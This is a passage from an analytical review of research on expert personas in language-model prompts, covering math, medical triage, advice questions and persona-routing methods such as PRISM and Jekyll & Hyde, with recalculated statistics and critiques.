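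If mathematical ability came entirely from pretraining, there should be no such gap. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained several Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. About 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, but accuracy in mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising with more. They also trained Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 chat examples or 1,000 school maths problems. The chat-trained version solved 14.7 per cent of new maths problems and the maths-trained version 46.5 per cent, but GPT-4o preferred the chat-trained version's answers 84.4 per cent of the time. The original evidence for the hypothesis also came from preference judgments, so it has the same weakness as much of the evidence for expert personas.

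Even scores on factual questions can depend on training after pretraining. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's training data ended. The pretrained model answered 8 per cent of the direct questions correctly. A version trained to recall relevant facts and reason from them got 32 per cent right, although its extra training contained none of the new facts.

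Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend a more precise version of the hypothesis. They measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the model's weights. A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo3-32B's score on school maths problems from below 30 per cent to 72.2 per cent. This is strong evidence that the pretrained model already had most of what it needed to solve them.

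The same measure does not support separating mathematics from format. The researchers needed a program of about 5 million bits to bring the pretrained Olmo3-7B to its best score on maths, and one of about 25 million bits for a test of following explicit instructions. Nobody can prove that a program is the shortest possible, so both figures are upper limits, and the two best scores may not be equally demanding. Still, following format instructions was not obviously the more superficial skill.

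Many current models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Researchers disagree on whether this adds abilities. A pretrained model that solves a problem on one try in 20 has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If training makes it succeed nearly every time, it has become more reliable at something it could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews experiments that fit this description and others in which models that had learned two functions separately then learned to combine them.

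Qu argues that the answer depends on the model's state before reinforcement learning. This training can strengthen solutions the model sometimes finds, but it has nothing to reward if the model never finds one. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing lines of reasoning, though prolonged training can extend them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that knowing the training method isn't enough to tell which has happened. So whether mathematics "comes from pretraining" may vary by model.

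### How the tasks were sorted

Hu and colleagues list reasoning without worked examples among the abilities that pretraining supplies. But they class MT-Bench's reasoning category as alignment-dependent, along with STEM and extraction, because grades in these categories reward structured formatting. They class mathematics, coding and the humanities as pretraining-dependent because these need precise recall or strict chains of logic.

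It is hard to find a principle that separates reasoning from mathematics. Both require a chain of logical steps, and a clear layout could improve the grade in either. The personas don't explain the difference, since the longest version of each puts correctness first. The placement of STEM is equally hard to explain, because science answers depend on recalled facts, and Hu and colleagues treat STEM as a test of knowledge when the questions come from MMLU.

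The results do separate the two groups. For Qwen2.5-7B, grades rose in the five categories that Hu and colleagues call alignment-dependent and fell in the three they call pretraining-dependent. They explain what each group has in common after reporting the scores, and don't describe assigning categories to groups beforehand. With the categories grouped by result, Qwen's scores could not have contradicted the hypothesis.

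The sorting's predictions could have failed on the other four models in the paper's main table. The next table counts the categories in which a matched persona moved the grade in the predicted direction.

| Model | Correct predictions out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 |
| DeepSeek's Llama | 3 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen | 4 |
| All four | 17 of 32 |

Random guessing would give 16 correct predictions on average. Llama's result is respectable, since guessing would do that well less than 4 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues would exclude the two reasoning-distilled models, whose gains followed their own later training. That leaves 10 correct predictions out of 16. Many of the changes are also too small to be significant. A fairer test would have people who had not seen any scores rate how much each of the 80 questions depends on recall, then check whether those ratings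 predict the persona's effect.

### One task with opposite results

In medicine, a persona's effect changes direction within a single task, so sorting tasks better would not help. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical language models on triage, deciding how urgently each patient needs care. Four were HuatuoGPT-o1 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the fifth was MedGemma-27B. The cases were 1,466 emergency-department patients with a suspected stroke or "mini-stroke" and 201 people with routine complaints. For each case, the models chose between staying at home (A), routine care (B) and emergency care (C).

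The persona was a single sentence telling the model it was an emergency physician or nurse. These personas raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 on the primary care cases. The instructions and the three possible answers were the same in both settings, so a rule based on task type would have to predict the same effect in both.

Abdullahi and colleagues report that the two effects largely cancel when combined, leaving a modest gain. But if each case counted equally, a 20-point gain on the 1,466 emergency cases and a 10-point loss on the 201 routine ones would raise overall accuracy by about 16 points. Either the combined figure gives the routine cases more weight, or the typical gain on emergencies was well below 20 points.

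The researchers also measured "risk propensity", the share of all cases that a model classifies as emergencies, correctly or not. Medical roles raised it by up to 21 percentage points. A model that classifies more cases as emergencies will be right more often about stroke patients and wrong more often about people with minor complaints. This could explain much of both effects even if the persona didn't add or remove any medical knowledge.

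Abdullahi and colleagues therefore describe personas as behavioural priors. In statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing the evidence, and the evidence then shifts it:

odds of an emergency = prior odds × strength of the evidence

Suppose a patient's symptoms favour a routine problem by two to one. A model that starts from even odds will choose routine care. A model that starts from three to one in favour of an emergency will end at three to two in favour of an emergency and send the patient to hospital, even though it weighs the symptoms in the same way. On this account, an expert persona brings the habits of a job, which help when they suit the cases at hand.

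The habits are hard to control with adjectives. Abdullahi and colleagues also tried "bold" and "cautious" emergency physicians. HuatuoGPT-72B classified 72 per cent of cases as emergencies with the cautious persona and 69 per cent with the bold one. With MedGemma the order reversed, at 85 per cent for cautious and 87 per cent for bold. "Cautious" could mean sending more patients to hospital or being slower to declare an emergency, and the models may have interpreted it differently.

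### Letter probabilities and written labels in triage

The triage study also bears on whether a persona changes a model's preferences or only what it writes. For each case, the researchers recorded the letter with the highest probability and the letter in the written answer. Their consistency rate is

CR = 100 × (answers where the two letters match) / (answers with a readable letter)

The medical personas changed how often the letter a model wrote matched the letter it ranked highest. On emergency cases, they raised this rate by about 4 points for HuatuoGPT-72B and had mixed or neutral effects on other models. On primary care cases, they lowered it by about 20 points for some of the smaller models.

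Abdullahi and colleagues take a drop in consistency as a sign that the persona acts mainly while the model is writing its answer, and stable consistency as a sign that it has shifted the underlying preference. By that reading, personas work differently in different models, and scoring a small model by letter probability alone could badly misjudge a persona's effect on its written answers. But the consistency rate doesn't show which letter was right. Separate accuracy figures for the most probable letter and the written letter, with and without each persona, would come close to settling what lower MMLU scores mean.

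The four HuatuoGPT models also write out their reasoning, which can lead them to change their answers. A mismatch in those models may therefore reflect sound reasoning as well as a persona's influence.

### How a change of habit can look like a change of skill

An invented example shows how much the mix of cases matters. Suppose a model must decide whether each case is an emergency. Without a persona, it flags 70 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other cases. With an emergency-physician persona, it flags 90 per cent of emergencies and wrongly flags 30 per cent of other cases.

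| | Emergencies flagged | Other cases flagged | Accuracy if 80% are emergencies | Accuracy if 20% are emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 70% | 10% | 74% | 86% |
| Persona | 90% | 30% | 86% | 74% |

The first accuracy figure is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74, because the model is right about 70 per cent of the emergencies and 90 per cent of the rest. The persona raises accuracy by 12 points in a ward where most patients are emergencies and lowers it by 12 in a clinic where few are.

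The model is no better or worse at telling the two kinds of case apart. By the signal-detection formulas used earlier for refusals, d′ is 1.81 with and without the persona. Only c changes, from 0.38 to −0.38, which means that the model needs less evidence before it flags a case. With p as the share of emergencies,

change in accuracy = p × (rise in emergencies flagged) − (1 − p) × (rise in other cases flagged)

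Both rises here are 20 points, so the persona breaks even when half the cases are emergencies. If the rises were 20 and 10 points, like the gain and loss in the triage study, it would break even when one-third of them are emergencies.

Accuracy also treats a missed stroke and a needless hospital trip as equally bad. Among 100 patients in the clinic, 20 of them emergencies, the persona cuts missed emergencies from 6 to 2 and raises false alarms from 8 to 24. The persona lowers accuracy, but anyone who considers a missed emergency more than four times as bad as a false alarm should prefer it.

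The refusal tests in Hu and colleagues' study are the extreme case. Every request is supposed to be harmful, so p is 1 and any rise in refusals counts as a gain.

Abdullahi and colleagues don't report d′, so their personas may have changed the models' skill as well as their habits. They also didn't test a family doctor or any other primary-care persona. A defender of expert personas could fairly object that the losses came from a mismatch, because an emergency physician is the wrong expert for routine complaints. If so, "medicine" is too broad a field for matching personas to questions, and a company would need to know how urgent a case was before choosing the expert to assess it.

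The evidence for medical personas is stronger on the study's open-ended questions. On 466 patient questions about risky subjects, LLM judges ranked answers from medical personas as safer and more helpful overall, though answers written without a persona ranked slightly higher in some categories, such as the safety of HuatuoGPT-72B's answers on health misinformation. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, also compared pairs of answers without knowing their source. They preferred the medical persona in 77.5 per cent of the safety comparisons where they were at least 50 per cent confident. They agreed only moderately with one another, and the researchers could measure that agreement on just 16 responses.

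### Advice and explanation

Xiao and colleagues separated requests for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain, from requests for an explanation. They used 1,140 open-ended questions built around 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded each answer without being told which prompt had produced it.

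Besides the plain "you are an expert" instruction, they tried choosing one of 38 longer role prompts for each question. A semantic search shortlisted roles, and Gemini Flash picked the most suitable one. This was their best persona condition overall.

| Quality | No persona | Chosen role | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.005 | −0.049 |
| Expert depth | 3.638 | 3.923 | +0.285 |
| Relevance | 4.749 | 4.780 | +0.031 |
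| Safety | 4.693 | 4.809 | +0.116 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.550 | −0.346 |
| Being up to date | 3.952 | 3.911 | −0.041 |

The published average grade falls slightly, from 4.390 to 4.382. A plain average of the six rows is 4.330 in both columns, so the published average must use unequal weights or omit some grades. Whether the persona helps overall depends on how the grades are combined. Someone who cared more about depth and safety than about understanding the answer quickly would use it.

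Clarity fell partly because the model followed the role prompts, which Xiao and colleagues wrote to encourage professional terminology and a specialist's way of framing a problem. Jargon makes answers harder to read. Clarity also had less room to improve than depth, because without a persona it was already close to the maximum of 5, while depth was the lowest of the six grades.

For the 850 advisory questions, the chosen role raised the average grade from 4.376 to 4.403. For the 284 conceptual questions, it lowered the average from 4.435 to 4.319. The loss is about four times the gain, so the role would raise the overall average only if more than about 80 per cent of the questions were advisory, and in this set 75 per cent were. As with triage, a different mix of questions could have reversed the overall result.

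Results also differed by field. The chosen role scored higher than no persona in medicine (4.457 against 4.394) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), but lower in the other four fields. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people with medical or psychological questions want caution and structured guidance, which an expert role encourages. This fits the idea of a behavioural prior well, since a doctor's habit of mentioning risks and saying when to seek help is useful to someone with chest pain but clutters an explanation of interest rates.

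These differences are small, and they come from one answering model, one judge and invented questions. The judge may also score professional wording higher even when it doesn't improve the answer. Still, dividing tasks into open-ended ones and exams cannot explain why the results for advice and explanation differed. Ji and colleagues found both a gain and a loss within the same answers, which had more expert depth but broke more of the user's constraints.

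### The model's training as the dividing line

A third possibility is that a model's training matters more than the task. Hu and colleagues allow for this when they argue that heavier instruction tuning makes a model more sensitive to personas. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes models less sensitive to them. The claims concern different kinds of post-training, so both could be true.

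Oh and colleagues gave models 16 personas, including a maths expert, a carpenter, a kindergarten child and someone "dumb", and measured

persona stability = accuracy with the worst persona / accuracy with the best persona

A score of 1 means the persona makes no difference. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen3 models scored 0.88 to 0.97, Llama 3 models 0.50 to 0.93, and Gemma 3 models 0.50 to 0.92. This fits the claim, because developers used verifiable rewards most heavily for Qwen3, partly for Gemma 3, and not for these Llama models.

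Model size also explains much of the variation. Among the Llama models, stability was 0.50 with 1 billion parameters, 0.71 with 8 billion and 0.93 with 70 billion. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned from the outputs of larger ones instead of going through this reinforcement learning.

The measure is also weak evidence about expert personas. Llama 3.3 70B solved 67.5 per cent of the problems when told it was dumb and between 70.8 and 72.6 per cent with each of the other 15 personas. Most of this model's instability therefore came from the "dumb" prompt, which no company would use. The maths expert persona did no better than the irrelevant carpenter persona, scoring 71.8 per cent against 72.6.

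Oh and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by training copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same school maths problems in different ways. In their own method, PerMix-RLVR, each problem comes with a randomly chosen persona in the system prompt, and the reward still depends only on the answer. None of the training personas appeared in the tests. These are the accuracies on MATH500, in per cent.

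| Further training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 46.0 | 42.5 | 0.619 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 30.3 | 37.2 | 34.6 | 0.805 |
| Verifiable rewards | 34.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 0.675 |
| Verifiable rewards with mixed personas | 41.0 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 0.818 |

Ordinary training with verifiable rewards made the model only slightly more stable. Imitating worked solutions made it much more stable, but mainly by lowering the best score by almost 9 points. Mixing in personas gave the best result, because it raised the worst score by 12 points and kept most of the improvement in the best score.

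The effect did not carry over reliably to other tasks. On easy programming problems, ordinary training on maths with verifiable rewards lowered stability from 0.741 to 0.721, while the version with mixed personas raised it to 0.767. So this alternative to the task-type explanation also depends on the task.

Oh and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why such training should help. If μ is the model's accuracy with a given persona before training, then ideal training with that persona in the prompt gives

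accuracy after training = kμ / (kμ + 1 − μ)

where k is larger the further training allows the model to move from its starting point. With k = 10, a persona that scored 30 per cent rises to 81, and one that scored 50 rises to 91. Stability improves from 0.60 to 0.89.

The formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by k for every persona, so the better persona has 2.3 times the odds of the worse one both before and after training. In terms of odds, the model is as sensitive to personas as before, and the gap in percentage points has shrunk because both scores are nearer to 100. The same effect may explain some of the apparent stability of large, well-trained models, in which case their persona effects could grow again on harder problems. Stability was lower for every Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, a much harder set, though with only 30 problems a few lucky answers can change the ratio substantially.

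Training for correct answers may also make a model worse at playing a role. An LLM judge compared maths answers that two models wrote in the role of a kindergarten child. It rated Llama-3.1-8B's answer more childlike than Qwen3-32B's in 50 per cent of pairs and less childlike in 33 per cent. The models differ in much more than their training, but the result suggests that a persona might stop affecting accuracy because the model has partly stopped following it.

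### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about experiments that researchers could run with the triage cases.

| Experiment | Task type | Behavioural prior | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician on urgent and routine cases | Same direction on both | Better on urgent cases, worse on routine ones | Depends on the model, not the case |
| Family doctor on the same cases | Same direction as the emergency physician | Worse on urgent cases, better on routine ones | Depends on the model, not the case |
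| Ability to tell cases apart (d′) | Falls if the task needs recall | Little change | Depends on the model |
| Same model after verifiable-reward training with mixed personas | Same direction as before | Same direction as before | Smaller differences between personas |

The behavioural prior is the only one of the three that predicts the result with emergency physicians. It also fits the finding that system prompts mostly change how willing models are to refuse and have little effect on how well they recognise harm. And it gives a reason why personas rarely raise scores on multiple-choice exams. Correct answers are spread fairly evenly across the letters, so favouring one letter cannot help, and a physicist's professional habits have little to do with choosing among four options.

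Training better explains why the same persona has a large effect on one model and almost none on another. The two accounts are compatible. Training determines how strongly a persona changes the model's behaviour, and whether the change helps depends on what the cases call for and what graders reward. Task type would then be a rough stand-in for those last two things. It works fairly well for polite emails, where graders reward a professional writer's habits, but badly for triage, where the right habit depends on the patient.

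The behavioural-prior account can explain too much, because after any result someone can say that the persona's habits did or didn't suit the task. Sorting MT-Bench's categories by their scores has the same fault. To avoid it, researchers would have to measure the habit before looking at accuracy. They can do this for risk propensity, because counting how often a model says "emergency" requires no answer key. They could measure how much the persona changes that count on one set of patients, use the change and the known share of emergencies in a second set to predict how accuracy will change there, and then check the prediction against the answers. Running the test with a family doctor persona as well as an emergency physician would also show whether the losses on routine cases came from choosing the wrong expert.

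## Applying a persona only where it helps

If a persona helps with some queries and hurts with others, a system could switch it on only for the first kind. Kim, Yang and Jung (2025), in *Persona is a Double-Edged Sword*, give an idea of how much that could be worth. They had a model answer AQuA's algebra questions with a persona and without one. On 15.75 per cent of the questions, only the answer with the persona was right, and on 13.78 per cent, only the answer without it was. Using the persona every time therefore gains 2 points, while using it only where it helps would gain almost 16. For anything in between,

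change in accuracy = a × (share the persona fixes) − b × (share it spoils)

where a and b are the fractions of each group on which the system applies the persona. With a at 0.7 and b at 0.3, the gain would be about 7 points. The real ceiling is lower than 16, because some of these disagreements are ordinary variation between runs, which no system can predict.

Selective use also tests the task-type account. If the type of task determines a persona's effect, a system given only the query should be able to learn when a persona helps. Even without task-type labels, it should learn to use personas for emails and harmful requests and leave them off for exam questions. In earlier attempts at selection, Zheng and colleagues' classifier picked roles little better than chance, and Xiao and colleagues found that choosing better roles did not remove the trade-off between depth and clarity. But those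 systems always used a role and only chose which one.

### PRISM's five stages

Hu and colleagues built PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling), a system that can also choose no persona. It stores the personas' behaviour in an adapter, a detachable set of extra weights, and a small network called a gate turns the adapter on or off for each query. The finished system needs no persona in its prompt. The model generates all its own training data, starting from the long versions of the twelve personas.

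1. **Write queries.** For each persona cₖ, the model writes queries x that would benefit from that persona's expertise.
2. **Answer twice.** The model writes a plain answer, y₀ ~ P(· | x), and one with the persona in its prompt, yₖ ~ P(· | cₖ, x). The symbol ~ means "sampled from".
3. **Compare.** The same model judges the two answers side by side, then again in the opposite order. The label t(x) is 1 if the persona's answer wins both times and 0 otherwise.
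4. **Train the gate.** The gate computes R(x) = σ(W · h(x)), a number between 0 and 1, and training makes it match the label by minimising −t log R − (1 − t) log(1 − R).
5. **Train the adapter.** Using only the queries where the persona won, training minimises D_KL(P(yₖ | cₖ, x) ‖ P′(yₖ | x)), where P′ is the model with the adapter and without the persona.

In stage 4, h(x) is the model's internal representation of the query, taken at the last token after the first layer. The adapter changes only later layers, so the gate receives the same input whether the adapter is on or off. The formula shows a one-layer gate, but the gate Hu and colleagues trained has three layers. The adapter turns on when R(x) is at least 0.5.

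Stage 5 is a form of distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a "teacher". Here both are the same model, but only the teacher has the persona in its prompt. KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

Suppose the teacher, playing a professional writer, starts an email with "Subject" 80 per cent of the time and "Dear" 20 per cent, while the student uses them 20 and 80 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.83. If training moves the student to 70 and 30 per cent, the divergence falls to 0.03, and it reaches zero when the student's percentages match the teacher's.

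The adapter uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to each large weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. At rank 16, which Hu and colleagues used, B and A together hold only 128,000. The whole adapter has about 21 million numbers, compared with 7 billion in the model, and training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

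Training also includes a penalty, at half weight, for departing from the original model on queries where the persona lost.

### An email and a biology question

Suppose the email to a supervisor is a training query. The judge picks the writer persona's version, which has a subject line and a numbered list, whichever version it sees first, so the query is labeled 1 and added to the adapter's training set. When a user later asks for a similar email, the gate might output 0.8, which turns the adapter on. The model then writes a subject line even though its prompt has no writer persona.

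Suppose the question is the recombinant-DNA one instead. Both answers are correct, and the judge picks whichever comes first. The persona answer wins in only one of the two orders, so the label is 0. On a later question of this kind, the gate might output 0.1, and the user gets exactly what the unmodified model would have written.

### What PRISM gained

The table gives each model's average, out of 100, over the same 15 MT-Bench, MMLU and refusal results as before. Hu and colleagues also trained an adapter that has no gate and so is always on.

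| Model | No persona | Matched persona in prompt | Adapter always on | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 73.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 | 71.4 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek's Llama | 49.1 | 49.6 | 47.1 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 50.6 |

PRISM has the best overall score for every model. Most of the improvement comes from MT-Bench, where the average grade rose by 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.25 for Mistral-7B and 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B. Assuming the two sets of grades are independent, the published standard errors imply that Llama's gain is more than three times its standard error and Mistral's is a little under twice its own. Qwen's gain is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

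Mistral's gain is hard to credit to personas. Matched personas had lowered its grades, yet an adapter trained to imitate persona answers raised them. Perhaps the few persona answers the judge preferred were better. But in stages 2 and 3, the model writes two answers and learns from the one the judge prefers, which could improve a model even without personas. Hu and colleagues would need to run the same pipeline on pairs of plain answers to rule this out.

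A simpler system can also test the task-type account. It would follow a fixed rule, applying the matched persona only in the refusal tests and the five MT-Bench categories that Hu and colleagues call alignment-dependent. Based on their published scores, this rule would get 74.1 overall on Qwen2.5-7B and 71.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, higher than PRISM on both. The Qwen result is partly circular, because the grouping matches Qwen's own scores. The Llama result is better evidence that task type is useful for deciding when to apply a persona. On Mistral-7B, however, the rule would get 75.3, well below the 79.9 for no persona, so the same rule can fail badly on another model.

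### Whether the gate protects knowledge

PRISM left MMLU scores almost unchanged, which Hu and colleagues present as a benefit of selective use. The right way to test that claim is to compare PRISM with the ungated adapter.

| Model | No persona | Matched persona in prompt | Adapter always on | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
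| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek's Llama | 53.1 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 52.7 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen | 52.6 | 34.4 | 52.6 | 52.6 |

The adapter did almost no harm to Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek's Qwen even when it was always on, so the gate had little to prevent. A persona in the prompt lowered Llama's MMLU score by 22 points, but training the model to give persona-style answers did not lower it. This suggests that the MMLU losses came more from the text in the prompt than from expert-like behaviour, though the adapter may have learned only a weak version of that behaviour.

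Qwen2.5-7B is the only model on which the gate could make much difference. Its MMLU score fell by 4.3 points when the adapter was always on, but did not fall with the gate, which sent about 6 per cent of MMLU questions to the adapter. A gate that opened at random on 6 per cent of questions would lower the score by only about 0.06 × 4.3, or 0.3 points. The preserved score therefore shows that the adapter was nearly always off, but is little evidence of whether the gate chose well among the MMLU questions.

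The contrast with other tests is better evidence of routing. The same gate sent 73 to 78 per cent of harmful requests to the adapter, and 10 to 100 per cent of MT-Bench queries, depending on the category. Across the 15 results, the share sent to the adapter correlated with the effect of a matched persona (r = 0.65). The task-type account predicts this correlation, which appeared even though the gate was given no task labels.

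However, the gate may be responding to the format of MMLU. Each MMLU question comes with five worked examples and four lettered options, while the gate was trained on queries the model had written. After one layer, the model has done little more than mix information about the words, which may be enough to detect a list of options but not to determine whether a question depends on recall. Hu and colleagues could test this by asking the MMLU questions in plain sentences, without examples or options. If the gate then opened for half of them, it would have learned to detect the exam format.

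### Where the routing falls short

The gate matched its training labels 68.8 per cent of the time. It learned from 600 queries, of which the persona had won 282, so a gate that never applied the persona would have scored 53 per cent. The labels are unreliable because they come from a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters judging its own answers. According to an appendix, a query also counts as a win if any of the personas beat the plain answer, which gives each query several chances to be a win by luck.

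PRISM raised average refusal rates on the safety tests for Qwen but not for Llama. Llama refused at the same rate under PRISM as with no persona on all three tests, averaging 52.9 per cent, although the safety monitor persona had raised the average to 62.0. The gate evidently left the adapter off for nearly all of these requests. Turning it on wouldn't have helped, because Llama refused slightly less with the adapter always on than the original model did. Qwen's average rose from 60.3 to 63.7 per cent, about half the gain from the prompted persona. Oddly, Qwen averaged only 59.6 with its adapter always on. If both systems used the same adapter, the gate must have been very good at finding the requests where the adapter refused and the original model didn't. Hu and colleagues may instead have trained the two adapters separately, in which case the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect.

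With the two reasoning-distilled models, the gate sent 97.6 and 99.4 per cent of queries to the original model. Hu and colleagues explain that the winning answers were mostly in maths and coding, where the model's existing knowledge limits improvement. But the gate switched off the persona's behaviour in coding, one of the areas where it had seemed most useful. A matched persona in the prompt had raised the coding score of DeepSeek's Qwen from 5.10 to 6.55, while PRISM scored 5.15.

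Hu and colleagues have not tested PRISM on models larger than 8 billion parameters, and they left out their mixture-of-experts model because fine-tuning it was unstable. Developers also can't merge PRISM's adapter with others using the standard methods, which are designed for adapters that are always on.

### Answering both ways and choosing

Kim and colleagues' method, Jekyll & Hyde, doesn't need to predict whether a persona will help. The model first names a job suited to the question, such as "accountant" for a problem about sharing profits, then answers both with and without that persona. If the answers differ, the model compares them twice, once in each order, and repeats this until the two verdicts agree. After five failed attempts, it returns "Can't answer", which happened on at most 3.2 per cent of the questions in any test.

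They ran it on the same twelve reasoning tests as Kong and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with each test counting equally. The "fixed persona" is chosen by hand for a whole test.

| Model | No persona | Fixed persona | Persona for each question | Jekyll & Hyde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.2 | 84.1 | 84.7 | 86.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.6 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3-8B | 78.1 | 77.5 | 78.4 | 80.3 |

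The paper's headline gain of 9.98 points, for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, is measured against using no persona, and the gain over using the persona alone is 1.5 points. A test of joining the last letters of words accounts for 6.1 of the 9.98 points, because GPT-4's score on it rose from 19.8 per cent without a persona to about 93 per cent with one. That jump resembles the one Kong and colleagues found in ChatGPT, where the role mainly got the model to write out its steps.

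Selecting between the answers, the step relevant to routing, added 1.5 to 1.9 points for all three models. To check whether extra computation could explain the gain, Kim and colleagues had the model answer several times and took the most common answer. On AQuA, GPT-4 scored 70.9 per cent with four plain answers and 73.2 with six persona answers. Jekyll & Hyde scored 76.9 with an average of 3.8 model runs. It also beat voting in the other three comparisons.

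Voting doesn't use a judge, though, and the judge may account for much of the improvement. An earlier version of the paper (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2024) includes the judge's prompt, which has the judge solve the question step by step before comparing the answers, so the judge makes a third attempt at the problem. A fairer control would give the same judge two answers generated without a persona.

The judge also misses much of the possible gain. On the coin-flip test, GPT-4 scored 75.9 per cent with the persona and 80.3 with Jekyll & Hyde, while a perfect judge would have raised the score to 88.8. No judge can help when both answers are wrong. Where Kim and colleagues counted model runs, the method used between 3.8 and 4.4 per question, compared with one for an ordinary answer.

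The persona helped on some questions within each kind of test. The task-type account implies that the system should leave it off nearly everywhere, because all twelve tests have answer keys and six are arithmetic. But for Llama 3-8B, the fixed persona raised accuracy on five tests, including three of the arithmetic ones, and lowered it on the other seven.

### Newer ways to switch

*Persona Switch* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2026) chooses between prompts with and without the persona at each step of the reasoning. The model writes the next paragraph under each prompt, and the system keeps the one with the larger average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, since a large gap is meant to indicate confidence. Both versions then continue from the chosen paragraph.

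On five reasoning tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 69.7 per cent with no persona, 67.6 with role-play and 74.5 with Persona Switch. Choosing between the two prompts' paragraphs at random scored 71.5, which also beat either prompt alone, so part of the benefit comes from mixing the prompts without knowing when the persona helps. Choosing by confidence, as Persona Switch does, added another 3 points. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, comparing whole answers worked less well than comparing paragraphs (38.6 against 44.9 per cent on AQuA). This suggests that the better prompt can change partway through a problem, which a gate that chooses once per query could not adjust to.

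Looking up similar past questions requires less computation. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B high or low levels of five personality traits by altering its internal activations. For each new question, their system finds the past question with the most similar wording and recommends every personality that solved it. They report 52.3 per cent on GPQA with this method, compared with 42.0 per cent for the best single setting.

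That figure is closer to an upper limit on accuracy than a measurement of it, because Chen and colleagues count a question as solved if any recommended personality solves it. Some of those successes must be luck, as when one picks the best of Zheng and colleagues' roles after the fact. The GPQA sample also had only 44 questions. Even with this generous counting, the method scored 67.2 per cent on school maths, below the 72.2 per cent the unaltered model scored on the full test. Chen and colleagues studied personality traits, so their results apply only indirectly to expert personas.

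The most successful switching comes from a related problem, in which the persona describes the user. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaDual*, trained Qwen3-8B to begin each response with a marker for either a general mode, which ignores the description, or a personalised mode, which uses it. They had the model answer each training question equally often in both modes. Their formula for the training signal simplifies to

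signal = reward for this answer − average reward in the other mode

so training favours whichever mode gives better answers to that question. They also gave extra weight to the marker itself, since the choice of mode would otherwise have little influence in a long response.

The table shows average accuracy on five tests with answer keys, in per cent. The comparable score with no description was 54.7.

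| System | Irrelevant description | Relevant description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 46.0 | 53.1 |
| Separate router chooses the mode | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| Model trained to choose the mode | 54.0 | 57.5 |

With an irrelevant description, the trained model came within a point of the score for no description, and it did better than the separate router in both conditions. Training took about 18,000 examples, thirty times as many as PRISM's gate had. The gain with relevant descriptions is less certain because GPT-4o wrote them after reading each question, so some may have contained hints about the answer.
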